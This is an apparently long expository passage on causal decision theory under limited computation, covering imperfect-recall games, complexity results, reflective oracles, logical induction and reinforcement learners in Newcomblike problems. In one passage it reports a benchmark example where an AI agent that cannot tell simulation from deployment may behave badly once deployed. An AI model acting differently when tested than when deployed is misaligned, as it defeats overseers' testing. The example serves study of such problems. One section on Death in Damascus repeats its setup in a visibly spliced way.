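For values of c in between, he needs a credence that he is at the first exit. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, use a method called *generalized thirding*. It divides the expected number of visits to a place by the expected number of visits to all the places that the agent can't tell apart from it. The driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on a fraction c of trips, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/(1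 + c). As a causal decision theorist, he also treats what he does at the other exit as fixed, because his present act doesn't affect it. Then

U(exit) = 4c / (1 + c)
U(drive on) = (4 − 2c) / (1 + c).

Exiting and driving on have the same expected value when c is 2/3. The driver is then 60% confident that he is at the first exit. Exiting is worth 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 on average if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so its expected value is also 1.6. Joyce's illustrative rule would move c from 0.5 to 0.600, 0.636 and 0.652, approaching 2/3 without reaching it, whereas solving the equation gives 2/3 directly.

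The same policy is the best one he could have chosen before setting out. His average payoff per trip is 4c(1 − c) + c², or 4c − 3c², which is highest at 2/3, where it is 4/3. (On the road he expects 1.6 because thirding counts a trip twice if he gets past the first exit.)

Both acts now tie, but the driver can't just pick one. If he always breaks the tie by driving on, he earns 1, and if he always breaks it by exiting, he earns 0. Causal decision theory permits either act at any one exit, since it holds his behavior at the other exit fixed. To earn 4/3, he has to drive on with probability 2/3, using something like a weighted coin, though a fair coin would already earn him 1.25. So recognizing a tie and picking, the shortcut that worked for the man in Damascus, is not enough here.

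### Where gradient methods stop

The driver's average payoff changes with c at the rate 4 − 6c. This rate equals the advantage of driving on over exiting, multiplied by the expected number of exits he reaches. Tewolde and colleagues prove a similar relation for every problem in which a single agent forgets things. They conclude that the equilibria of causal decision theory with generalized thirding are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the agent's average payoff. At such a point, no small permitted shift in the agent's probabilities improves the payoff to first order. Gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy in the direction that improves it fastest, stop at these points.

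An agent may stop at an equilibrium with a poor policy. In one of their examples, she may face the same choice twice without being able to tell the first time from the second. To earn 5, she has to take the left option the first time and the right option the second. Always taking the center option earns nothing, but changing just one of those choices wouldn't earn the 5 either, so this policy is an equilibrium. If she chose left or right with equal probability each time, she would earn 1.25 on average.

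How hard it is to find an equilibrium depends on the precision required. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding one to very high precision is complete for the problem class CLS ("continuous local search"). Their proof that the problem is in CLS assumes that one can easily calculate a minimum for how often the agent visits any situation she visits at all, as one can for the driver. Problems in CLS amount to walking uphill on a smooth, bounded landscape until no step leads noticeably higher. Such a place always exists, but the walk to it may be extremely long. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it, so a fast algorithm for one complete problem would yield fast algorithms for the whole class. An algorithm is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists doubt that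 fast algorithms exist for all of CLS.

Finding the best policy is harder still. It is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. One of the proofs starts with a logical formula made up of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Chance selects a clause, and the agent has to declare each of its three variables true or false, without knowing which clause it is or what she has already declared. She earns 1 if her answers make the clause true. She can be certain of earning 1 only if some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause, and determining whether one exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

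Equilibria are easier to find than optimal policies because they only have to meet a weaker condition. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe an agent who chooses left or right twice and forgets her first choice before making the second. She earns 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times, and less than 1 for a mismatch. Going left both times is an equilibrium, and it would remain one if going right both times earned a million. Anyone who wants causal decision theory to find good policies will think that easier computation doesn't justify accepting such a poor result. A causal decision theorist can reply that, at each choice, the agent can't do better by changing that choice alone.

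### A twin makes the problem harder

The 2024 paper also covers problems with several agents, for which finding a causal equilibrium is complete for PPAD, a class that contains CLS and is probably larger. Problems in PPAD have solutions for the same reason that Nash equilibria exist: if you move the points of a solid region continuously without taking any of them outside it, at least one point ends up where it began. (A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing policy alone.) An algorithm can follow a path to such a point, but it may have no way to measure whether it is getting closer.

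| Task | Very high precision | Coarse precision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent: decide whether a policy can reach a target payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| One agent: find a causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | Fast algorithm exists |
| Several agents: find a causal equilibrium | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

At coarse precision, the permitted error shrinks only as fast as one over some power of the problem's size, whereas at very high precision it can shrink exponentially. Tewolde and colleagues point out that gradient methods are fast enough for a single agent at coarse precision. With several agents, coarse precision doesn't help, even if there are only two and each makes a single choice and forgets nothing.

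An agent deliberating alone about a twin or a predictor might seem to belong in the second row, but the problem she faces can be as hard as those in the third. Suppose that she has n acts, that her twin follows the same policy, and that she earns a(i, j) if she does i and the twin does j. If her policy gives act j the probability x(j), she expects the twin to do j with that probability. So

U(i) = Σ x(j) · a(i, j), with one term for every act j.

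Her policy x is ratifiable if no act has a U higher than the policy's average, Σ x(i) · U(i). If we treat the twin as a separate player who faces the same payoff table with the roles reversed, then both players using x is a Nash equilibrium exactly when this same condition holds. Her ratifiable policies are therefore exactly the game's *symmetric* Nash equilibria, those in which both players use the same policy.

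Symmetric games are as hard to solve as two-player games in general, because any two-player game can be turned into a symmetric one, as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) recall in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. One way is to shift the payoffs so that all are positive and let the agent choose from both players' acts. If she chooses one of the first player's acts and her twin chooses one of the second player's, she earns what the first player would have earned. If the roles are swapped, she earns what the second player would have earned. If both choose from the same player's acts, she earns nothing. A ratifiable policy for this problem has one part for each player's acts, and rescaling each part so that its probabilities sum to 1 gives an equilibrium of the original game. So a method that finds ratifiable policies in every twin problem would also find Nash equilibria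 in every two-player game, and that problem is PPAD-complete.

The same is true of equilibrium credences when an agent faces a predictor and her credences about the forecast match her act credences. This gives some support to Armendt's doubts that agents have a duty to find their equilibrium, though it shows only that some of these problems are hard, not that most are.

The driver's problem is easier because he and his other self earn the same payoff. A change that helps one helps both, so his average payoff measures his progress. The agent with a twin may lack such a measure, because when she shifts towards a better act, her twin shifts too, and this can leave her worse off. In the three-act example whose credences returned to their starting point after six rounds, no measure of progress can have risen in every round. If her payoff table is symmetrical, so that a(i, j) = a(j, i) for all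 i and j, her average payoff does measure progress and her problem is no harder than the driver's.

### An impossibility theorem and its reach

An equilibrium can be hard to calculate, and deliberation may never reach one, however long it continues. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove that for some games, no continuous adjustment rule without chance or memory converges to the Nash equilibria in the sense they require. Such a rule determines the players' next policies from their current ones alone.

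Their earlier preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), gives the full proof. The proof uses a game with two players and three acts each, whose equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of policies. The rule must bring the players to this loop and must have no other resting points or cycles, not even cycles that need arbitrarily small nudges to close. The proof shows that from some starting points the players never reach the loop, because the loop has a hole in the middle and the space of policies doesn't. A similar result holds for approximate equilibria with errors of up to about 9% of the payoff range, even if the payoffs change slightly.

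Biggar and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the theorem, explain that suitable rules exist for every game if this strict standard is relaxed so that each starting point only has to lead to some equilibrium. One such rule is to choose an equilibrium and move straight towards it, but an agent who could follow that rule would already know an equilibrium.

The theorem only partly carries over to a solitary deliberator, because two players can change their policies independently, but an agent and her twin always move together. The game in the proof is symmetric, so it can be read as a twin problem. A short calculation shows that this problem has only two ratifiable policies, always taking the first act and always taking the second, so the loop is gone. An agent would meet the theorem's standard if she moved toward the first policy from any starting point, at a speed that falls to zero only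 at these two policies. So this game, at least, doesn't show that deliberation about a twin must fail.

The computational obstacle does carry over. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if some rule always leads to a Nash equilibrium, and each of its steps is quick to compute, then every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. The conjecture is hard to prove because the rule may take exponentially many steps. They do prove the weaker result that if every game had such a rule with a quickly computable measure of progress, PPAD would be no larger than CLS.

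Their argument also applies to an agent with a twin, because finding her ratifiable policies is PPAD-hard. So unless the two classes coincide, no rule for deliberation can have quick steps, reach equilibrium in every twin problem and also let the agent measure her progress. Measuring progress would be especially useful to an agent with limited time, because it would help her decide whether to keep deliberating.

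### Small problems and large ones

These hardness results don't make Death in Damascus hard to solve, because they describe how worst-case computing time grows with the size of the problem, and the philosophers' examples have only two or three acts. The results are also conditional, since nobody has proved that the hardest problems in PPAD lack fast algorithms. Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP.

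Worst cases can also be rare. An equilibrium is *pure* if no player randomizes. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), when there are three or more players, no simple rule leads to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, except in some of the smallest games. But when there are many players relative to the number of acts, a simple rule succeeds in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have a pure equilibrium. This is encouraging, but it doesn't apply to an agent with a twin, which is in a two-player game, or to unstable problems, where no pure policy is ratifiable.

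There is more direct evidence about forgetful agents. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extends the class of problems that an algorithm can solve quickly, though not to agents like the driver, who can't tell whether they have faced the same choice before. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first set of benchmarks for decision problems with imperfect recall and tests several algorithms on 61 of them, the largest with millions of decision points and outcomes. A commercial solver that searches for the best policy finished only small problems, while methods that search for an equilibrium did much better. On one random problem with 23 million nodes, a version of *regret matching* came within a millionth of equilibrium in 23 minutes, while the best-tuned gradient descent took over three and a half hours. Regret matching compares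 each act with the current average, much as Skyrms's deliberator does, but it keeps running totals of the differences and sets the probabilities in proportion to the positive totals. The version that did best overall reached the target precision in 90% of the problems.

In the small problems where the solver could confirm the best payoff, the equilibrium methods usually found it too, but they aren't guaranteed to. In one of the paper's examples, a tester may simulate an AI agent up to twice before deploying it, each time with probability 4/5, and the agent can't tell simulation from deployment. If the agent behaves badly in a simulation, it earns nothing. Otherwise, it earns 10 for behaving badly once deployed and 1 for behaving well. Always behaving badly is an equilibrium and earns 2. Behaving well about 55% of the time is another and earns about 2.43. An agent that follows the gradient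 ends up at the first equilibrium if it starts with a 1% probability of behaving well, and at the second if it starts at 3%.

### Whether a near-tie is enough

These algorithms stop at an *approximate equilibrium*, a policy whose average payoff is within a small error of the best act's. The equilibrium-then-pick view requires an exact tie, and it isn't obvious that a near-tie is enough.

The permitted error has to suit the problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who takes one box gives up $1,000, which is slightly less than a thousandth of the range of payoffs. An agent who allowed errors of up to a thousandth of that range could therefore always take one box and still count as being in equilibrium, although causal decision theory is best known for rejecting that choice.

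A policy can also be nearly optimal on average while giving some probability to a bad act. If it gives a 1% probability to an act that is 50 units worse than the others, it falls short by only half a unit, but someone who picks freely among the acts with positive probability may lose all 50. That person needs a stricter kind of approximation, in which every act with positive probability is nearly the best. Tewolde and colleagues show that, for single agents, finding this kind of approximation is also CLS-complete at very high precision.

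Tewolde and colleagues note that some simple problems have only equilibria with irrational probabilities. We can construct one by giving the driver a third exit. If the second and third exits both take him home, which is now worth 1, and every other outcome is worth 0, his average payoff is c − c³, and the acts tie only when c is 1/√3, or about 0.577. A program that stores probabilities as fractions can get arbitrarily close to this value but can't reach it.

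Suppose the driver computes a probability of 0.577 for driving on. If he drives on with that probability at each exit, he earns 0.385 on average, practically the same as at the exact equilibrium. But given the corresponding credences, driving on is still better than exiting by about 0.0006. If he therefore drives on at every exit, he passes all three and earns nothing. Had he rounded to 0.578, exiting would have been slightly better, and acting on that difference would have made him leave at the first exit and earn nothing. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would have earned him 0.375 on average. Computing the equilibrium roughly thus barely lowers his payoff, unless he acts on the small difference that remains between the options.

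## Agents that reason about their own source code

The driver can solve for his equilibrium only because he can assign a probability to driving on. Isaac Levi thought that agents should not assign probabilities to acts they are still deciding about. An agent that can read its own program may be able to calculate what it will do, which would seem to refute Levi, but for some programs no correct calculation exists.

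### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that an agent shouldn't have credences about her own options. Suppose she does have them, and she prefers act a to act b. Someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she does a. She can take the bet and do a, so she should pay any price up to 10. If her credence in an act is the rate at which she will bet on it, she must be certain that she will do a. Levi also holds that an act isn't available to an agent who is certain she won't perform it. Her only option is then a, and a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out, which Levi calls "death to any non trivial account of rational choice".

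Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that she may be willing to take the bet and do a together without being willing to take the bet by itself. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi answers that the bet just doubles her list of options, so if she chooses the combination, she has no reason to doubt that she will carry out both halves. He seems right, but then the price she will pay is evidence of which act she prefers and not much evidence of how confident she is. Rabinowicz concludes that credences aren't always betting rates. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example that doesn't involve deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood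 to win a million dollars by doing so.

Hájek also questions whether being rational implies knowing what one will do. An agent can be certain that she will choose rationally and still need time to work out which option is rational. Until then, she can give the other options some credence. Levi could stipulate that an ideal agent sees the answer at once, but such an agent doesn't deliberate, and Hájek remarks that the slogan should then be "rationality crowds out deliberation". His reply is a good one for agents with limited time, since an agent who is interrupted hasn't finished working out which option is rational.

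Despite his title, Levi grants that an agent could coherently have credences about her own acts, as long as she didn't use them to calculate expected values, but he considers them "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. In Death in Damascus, however, the man can't compare the cities without such credences, because his credence about the book depends on his credence that he will go to Aleppo. Hájek makes this point about causal decision theory in general, and Rabinowicz uses the same story to illustrate it. Rabinowicz adds that these credences also let an agent spend less time thinking about unattractive options she is unlikely to choose, a use that matters more to an agent in a hurry.

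Even the result that Levi fears looks less alarming in this problem. At equilibrium, both cities are permissible and the man has ruled out neither, so the permissible options are the same as the available ones. Hájek thinks that an agent with tied options still faces a real choice. If the man had started with worse options, such as Podgorski's trip to Babylon, deliberation would have ruled them out.

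Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Joyce's own account, quoted in Liu and Price's *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), treats an agent's beliefs about her decisions as self-fulfilling. As an act comes to look better, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and this confidence is itself evidence that she will. Joyce infers that she may ignore any earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. This is slightly hard to reconcile with Murder Lesion, where Mary takes her initial 24% from statistics about shooters. If she may ignore those statistics, she could have started from a different figure, and she might then have been on the other side of the tie when she was interrupted.

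Liu and Price think that the dispute is mostly about words. Levi's side says that a deliberating agent's intentions become beliefs about her act only once she has formed them, while Joyce counts the intentions themselves as partly beliefs. Liu and Price also point out that an agent could carry a phone whose assistant assigns probabilities to the agent's next act. If the agent and the phone together count as one agent, that agent has credences about its own choices. This is persuasive about people, since nobody has settled what a credence is for a person. A less verbal question can be asked about a program, which is whether it can compute a correct probability for its own output and then act on that probability.

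### A program that does the opposite

A program cannot correctly calculate whether it will output 0 or 1 if it then outputs the other number. It either miscalculates or never finishes. If it tries to find the answer by running a copy of itself, it never finishes, because the copy starts by running another copy.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a decision problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option a₀ pays 1/2 for certain. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses a₀, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know what its program chooses. If it chooses a₀, then a₁ is worth 1 and it should have chosen a₁. If it chooses a₁, then a₁ is worth 0 and it should have chosen a₀. So no deterministic program can know its own choice and also choose the best option.

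The man in Damascus faces the same problem if he is a deterministic program and Death can read his code. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) claims that a free agent's choice will not always be predictable, even by someone with full information about the agent and even if the agent doesn't randomize. Extra computing power doesn't remove this limit. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers giving each player in a game a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A player with this device could predict ordinary programs but couldn't, in general, predict another player who also has one.

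### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues propose a different imaginary device. A *reflective oracle* takes a program M and a probability p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the true probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or randomize between them.

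This leeway is enough to deal with the contrary program. The program asks the oracle whether its own output is 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the program would always output 1. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, the borderline case in which the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for every program at once. Their proof relies on a fixed point, as do the proofs that equilibria exist.

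They then build a causal decision theorist that makes one call to the oracle. The agent has two acts, 0 and 1, with utilities between 0 and 1. To evaluate an act, it considers what would happen if its output were replaced by that act and everything else stayed the same. It writes a small program E that outputs 1 with probability

(U(1) − U(0) + 1) / 2.

E outputs 1 more than half the time exactly when act 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E does so, then does act 1 if the answer is yes and act 0 if it is no.

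Death in Damascus can be run through this construction. Let act 1 be going to Aleppo, let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let Death run the man's program, with access to the same oracle, to decide which city to write down. One entry in ten still goes wrong. If the man's program chooses Aleppo with probability q, the book names Aleppo with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. So

In Death in Damascus, suppose that Death predicts the agent's choice with 90% accuracy, that survival is worth 1 and death 0, and that the agent goes to Aleppo with probability q. The expected utilities are then U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8q and U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8q. If a program E outputs 1 with probability (U(Aleppo) − U(Damascus) + 1) / 2, then P(E outputs 1) = (0.8 − 1.6q + 1) / 2 = 0.9 − 0.8q.

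If q were below 1/2, E would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and q would be 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and q would be 0. The only consistent value is 1/2. The man therefore reaches Skyrms's equilibrium without any rounds of deliberation, and the oracle's random answer breaks the tie for him.

The oracle also breaks the tie with the right probabilities. When the ride to Aleppo costs one unit, the two cities have equal expected utility only if he goes there with probability 7/16, so the oracle answers yes with that probability. This is the version of the case in which "just pick" ran into difficulty.

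Fallenstein and colleagues assume, however, that separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when the question is the same. When Death runs the man's program, the answer Death gets from the oracle is therefore no guide to the answer the man will get. The book matches the man's choice only half the time, so he survives half the time. The oracle's answer to the man is like a coin toss that Death cannot foresee. Weirich's Death, who can foresee the toss, does not fit the construction, which requires the man's real situation to be the same as one in which someone sets his output to whatever he does output and leaves the book alone.

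The construction also doesn't determine which equilibrium an agent reaches when there are several. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In the twin problem, where matching on a pays 2 and matching on b pays 1, some reflective oracles make both twins choose a, and others make both choose b. If the twins used different oracles, one could choose a and the other b, and both would get nothing. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify, though it suggests that members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind, might come close to sharing one.

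### Guesses that are never marked as final

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that at least one is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce successive guesses at each answer that approach the correct one. The 2025 paper adds that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

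The program numbers all possible questions. At stage k it considers tables of answers to the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It spends k steps running each program that those questions are about, and checks whether the table is consistent with the outputs so far. If it is, the program tries to extend the table to stage k + 1. A table that has passed every check may still have no consistent extension, because one of the programs later produces an output that contradicts it. The search then has to go back and revise earlier answers.

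Leike and colleagues compare this to an *anytime algorithm*, which can be stopped at any moment and still give an answer. The answer will be close to correct if the program has run for long enough, but, as they note, we don't know how long that is. When Mary was interrupted, she could estimate how far she was from equilibrium, but someone who consults the stage-k guess cannot. Even if the guess has stayed the same for a million stages, it may change at the next.

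How much a wrong guess costs depends on how he uses it. Suppose that time runs out when the guess for his own probability of going to Aleppo is q, and that he tosses a coin weighted accordingly. If Death has run the same stages but can't foresee the coin, the man survives with probability

0.1 + 1.6q(1 − q).

A guess of 0.4 gives him a 48.4% chance of surviving, and a guess of 0.25 gives him 40%. A guess of 0 or 1 gives him only 10%, because Death then knows where he will be. The theorem doesn't rule out a guess of 0 or 1 at any particular stage. He would do better to ignore the guess and toss a fair coin, if he has one, but he knows this only because the problem is small enough to solve by hand.

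*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes the approach further. Its agents predict whole universes that include themselves, rather than an environment separate from them. These universes may contain agents that make predictions in the same way, and the paper proves that a suitable oracle exists for such agents. This gives a consistent account of what it would mean for an agent to include itself in its own predictions, but an existence proof doesn't help an agent that must produce a prediction by a deadline.

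### A market in unfinished computations

An agent with no oracle may still want a reasonable credence about the result of a calculation it hasn't finished. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this, because if a claim about the 87,653rd digit of π is true, it follows logically from any other truth, and a perfectly coherent agent must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns credences to such claims and revises them day by day, while a slower process proves theorems. The claims can be about the outputs of long-running programs or the algorithm's own credences.

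"Logical Induction" treats an algorithm's credences as prices. A share in a claim is worth a dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.5 means the algorithm will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that no fast trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. For example, if late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents, since a trader could otherwise profit by repeatedly buying or selling such claims.

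Suppose the man faces Death every day and uses such prices as his credences. Each day he looks up the price of the claim that his program will choose Aleppo. He goes to Aleppo if the price is below 50 cents and stays in Damascus otherwise, as causal decision theory recommends. If the price were 60 cents on infinitely many days, he would stay in Damascus on all of them, and a trader who sold a share each time would keep 60 cents per share. Buyers would profit in the same way if the price were repeatedly too low. So the price has to approach 50 cents, and the man's credence ends up close to the equilibrium without any paradox.

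His choice is still determined. If the price one day is 50.03 cents, he stays in Damascus, and a Death who has time to run the same algorithm will know that he does. Against this Death he survives one day in ten, though he thinks each morning that his chances are about even. He is in much the same position as the driver who acted on the tiny difference left by rounding. The reflective oracle avoided this problem by randomizing at the tie.

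Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their logical induction algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, that its good properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how fast they arrive, and that it is "not a decision-making algorithm", meaning that it doesn't decide what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation an agent will need for a given task. The theory also gives no guarantee for any single decision, because a sequence of prices would still count as a logical inductor if the prices of the first million days were replaced with arbitrary numbers.

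The agent's credences about acts he never performs can also be unreliable. If he never goes to Aleppo, the price of a share in "if I go to Aleppo, I survive" gives him no useful information, because no trader ever loses money by mispricing what would have happened. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor's credences fails for reasons of this kind, as Garrabrant himself pointed out. The agent could avoid the problem by sometimes acting at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require this.

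### Advice that keeps its promises

Oesterheld and colleagues no longer require an agent to predict itself or work out the reward each option would have brought. Their *boundedly rational inductive agent* faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses. A hypothesis is any fast program that, for each decision, recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also estimates the reward it will get, and it must satisfy two conditions. First, on average and in the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and the total reward in those tests must fall further and further short of the total promised.

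In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a hypothesis that always recommends a₀ and promises a reward of 1/2 is right every time. The agent therefore can't keep rejecting it, and the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 1/2 or above. Since the agent must not overestimate its rewards, it has to earn at least 1/2 on average. Option a₁ gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must come to choose a₀ almost all the time, without ever having to know what a₁ would have given.

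A causal decision theorist could object that a₁ would have paid 1 on nearly every one of those occasions. Machine learning commonly compares an agent's rewards with those of the options it passed up, and by that standard the agent has a regret of about 1/2 per round. But no deterministic agent can avoid regret here, and one that took a₁ every time would earn nothing. Equilibrium credences don't help much either. The two options tie when the agent is 50% confident that it will choose a₀, but if its program then picks a₁, it is certain to get nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends, and that they learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Their theory therefore describes how to choose without full self-prediction, but it isn't a way to carry out causal decision theory.

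The difference appears when Death in Damascus is repeated. If Death can always foresee what the agent's program will do, choosing either city succeeds one time in ten, so the agent learns to expect about 0.1 from each and has no reason to go back and forth between them. If the agent can also let an unforeseeable coin choose the city, that option yields 1/2 on average, and a theorem about options with random rewards guarantees that the agent will eventually average at least as much. The causal decision theorist who was 60% confident of going to Aleppo rejected such a coin.

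Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents can exist by constructing one that holds an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The winner pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the winner collects the resulting reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that none is permanently shut out of the auctions. In one example, the ith hypothesis on the list receives 1/(n · i²) in round n.

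A rough calculation shows that the theorem guarantees little by any particular deadline. Suppose a reliable hypothesis already wins the auctions by promising 1/2, and a better one is tenth on the list. The better one can't win until it has saved more than 1/2, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds if the allowance shrinks like 1/n and about 660 if it shrinks like 1/√n. Both schedules satisfy the theorem. However, the 1/√n schedule also gives bad advice more chances to win. A hypothesis that is second on the list and always recommends a₁ could win about 30 of the first thousand auctions, compared with 3 on the 1/n schedule.

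Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on any problem it might face. Their theory requires an agent that can't predict remote binary digits of π to bet on them at even odds eventually, but not the first time. An agent that faces Death only once, with an hour to decide, could go to either city and still satisfy every condition of the theory.

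## Reinforcement learners in environments that respond to their policy

A reinforcement learner tries acts, records the rewards and repeats the acts that earned high rewards more often. It doesn't need to predict its own choice. If it faced Death in Damascus every day, it might reach the equilibrium by experience alone. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies when this kind of learning succeeds.

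The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose a developer has the car choose at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it chose, so they treat it the same way every day. Careful days bring fewer accidents and add little travel time, so the developer makes every car drive carefully all the time. But once people know these cars rarely take risks, they cut them off and refuse to give way. Journeys take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment accurately measured the effects of careful driving for a car that mixes the two styles, but those results don't hold for a car that is always careful.

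The standard model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, doesn't allow for this. In that model, the reward and the agent's next situation depend only on its current situation and its act. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, they may also depend on its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each act in each situation. Most of the examples have just one situation. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death knows the policy but can't foresee how the agent's randomizing will turn out. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability p, so does Death, and

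U(Aleppo) = 10(1 − p)
U(Damascus) = 10p.

### What a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate Q(A) of what each act pays. After taking an act, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward it received:

new Q(A) = Q(A) + step size · (reward − Q(A)).

With several situations, the estimate also includes the value of what comes next. The agent then uses these values to choose acts. An *epsilon-greedy* agent takes the act with the highest value, except that with a small probability ε it tries another. A *softmax* agent takes each act with a probability proportional to exp(Q(A)/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a high temperature it chooses almost evenly among the acts, and at a low one it nearly always takes the act with the highest value. Both kinds of agent usually explore less as they learn.

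The main theorem is that if such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy. The theorem assumes that the agent becomes greedy in the limit and that its learned values become accurate if its policy converges. Common learning rules meet the second condition in continuous problems if the agent tries every act infinitely often and uses suitable step sizes. The proof starts from the fact that if the policy converges, so does each act's expected reward, and the learned values approach these expected rewards. Any act with a lower expected reward than the best one eventually has a lower learned value too, so the probability of taking it goes to zero. Every act that keeps a positive probability in the limit must therefore be among the best under that policy.

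In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. But under any fixed policy, taking both pays 5 more than taking one, so only taking both is ratifiable. A learner that keeps exploring therefore can't converge to always taking one box, even though that would earn it twice as much. This result agrees with causal decision theory, which recommends taking both boxes, although the learner does no causal reasoning.

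The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, the reward is 1 for act 1 and 0 for act 2, minus 100(x − 1/2)² in either case, where x is the probability that the agent takes act 1. An agent that mixes almost evenly gets about 0.5 on average. The only ratifiable policy is always to take act 1, which gets −24.

Once an agent stops exploring, its values need to be accurate only for the acts it still takes, so only those acts must yield the same reward. Any policy of always taking the same act meets this condition, including always taking one box. An agent could therefore keep taking one box and getting the million dollars simply because it no longer tries taking both.

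Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested four standard learning algorithms on a related problem. On a quarter of turns there is a button, and the agent gains 1 if it pushes the button and loses 1 if it doesn't. On the other turns, the agent loses 1 if a simulated copy of it would have pushed a button, and gains 1 otherwise. Never pushing earns an average of 0.5 per turn, and always pushing earns −0.5. After 100,000 steps, three of the algorithms had averaged between −0.45 and −0.50, and the fourth, PPO, −0.24. If the copies behave like the agents, the three pushed at least 95% of the time and PPO about 74%. This is roughly what we would expect from the theorem, since pushing is always better once the button is there, but averages over a whole run don't show how each algorithm would have ended up behaving.

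Bell and colleagues also prove that every continuous problem, one in which small changes of policy have only small effects, has a ratifiable policy. For any policy, we can hold the environment fixed as it would be under that policy and find all the policies that would be best in it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some policy is among the best in the environment it produces. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the policy makes more likely, and to Damascus if they are equally likely. An agent that is more likely to go to one city would do better going to the other, and an agent that mixes evenly would do better always going to Aleppo.

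### Learners that never get there

In the continuous version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An epsilon-greedy agent always chooses one city with probability 1 − ε, so its policy moves away from equal probabilities as ε shrinks. Since the agent can't converge to the ratifiable policy, and the theorem rules out convergence to any other, its policy does not converge.

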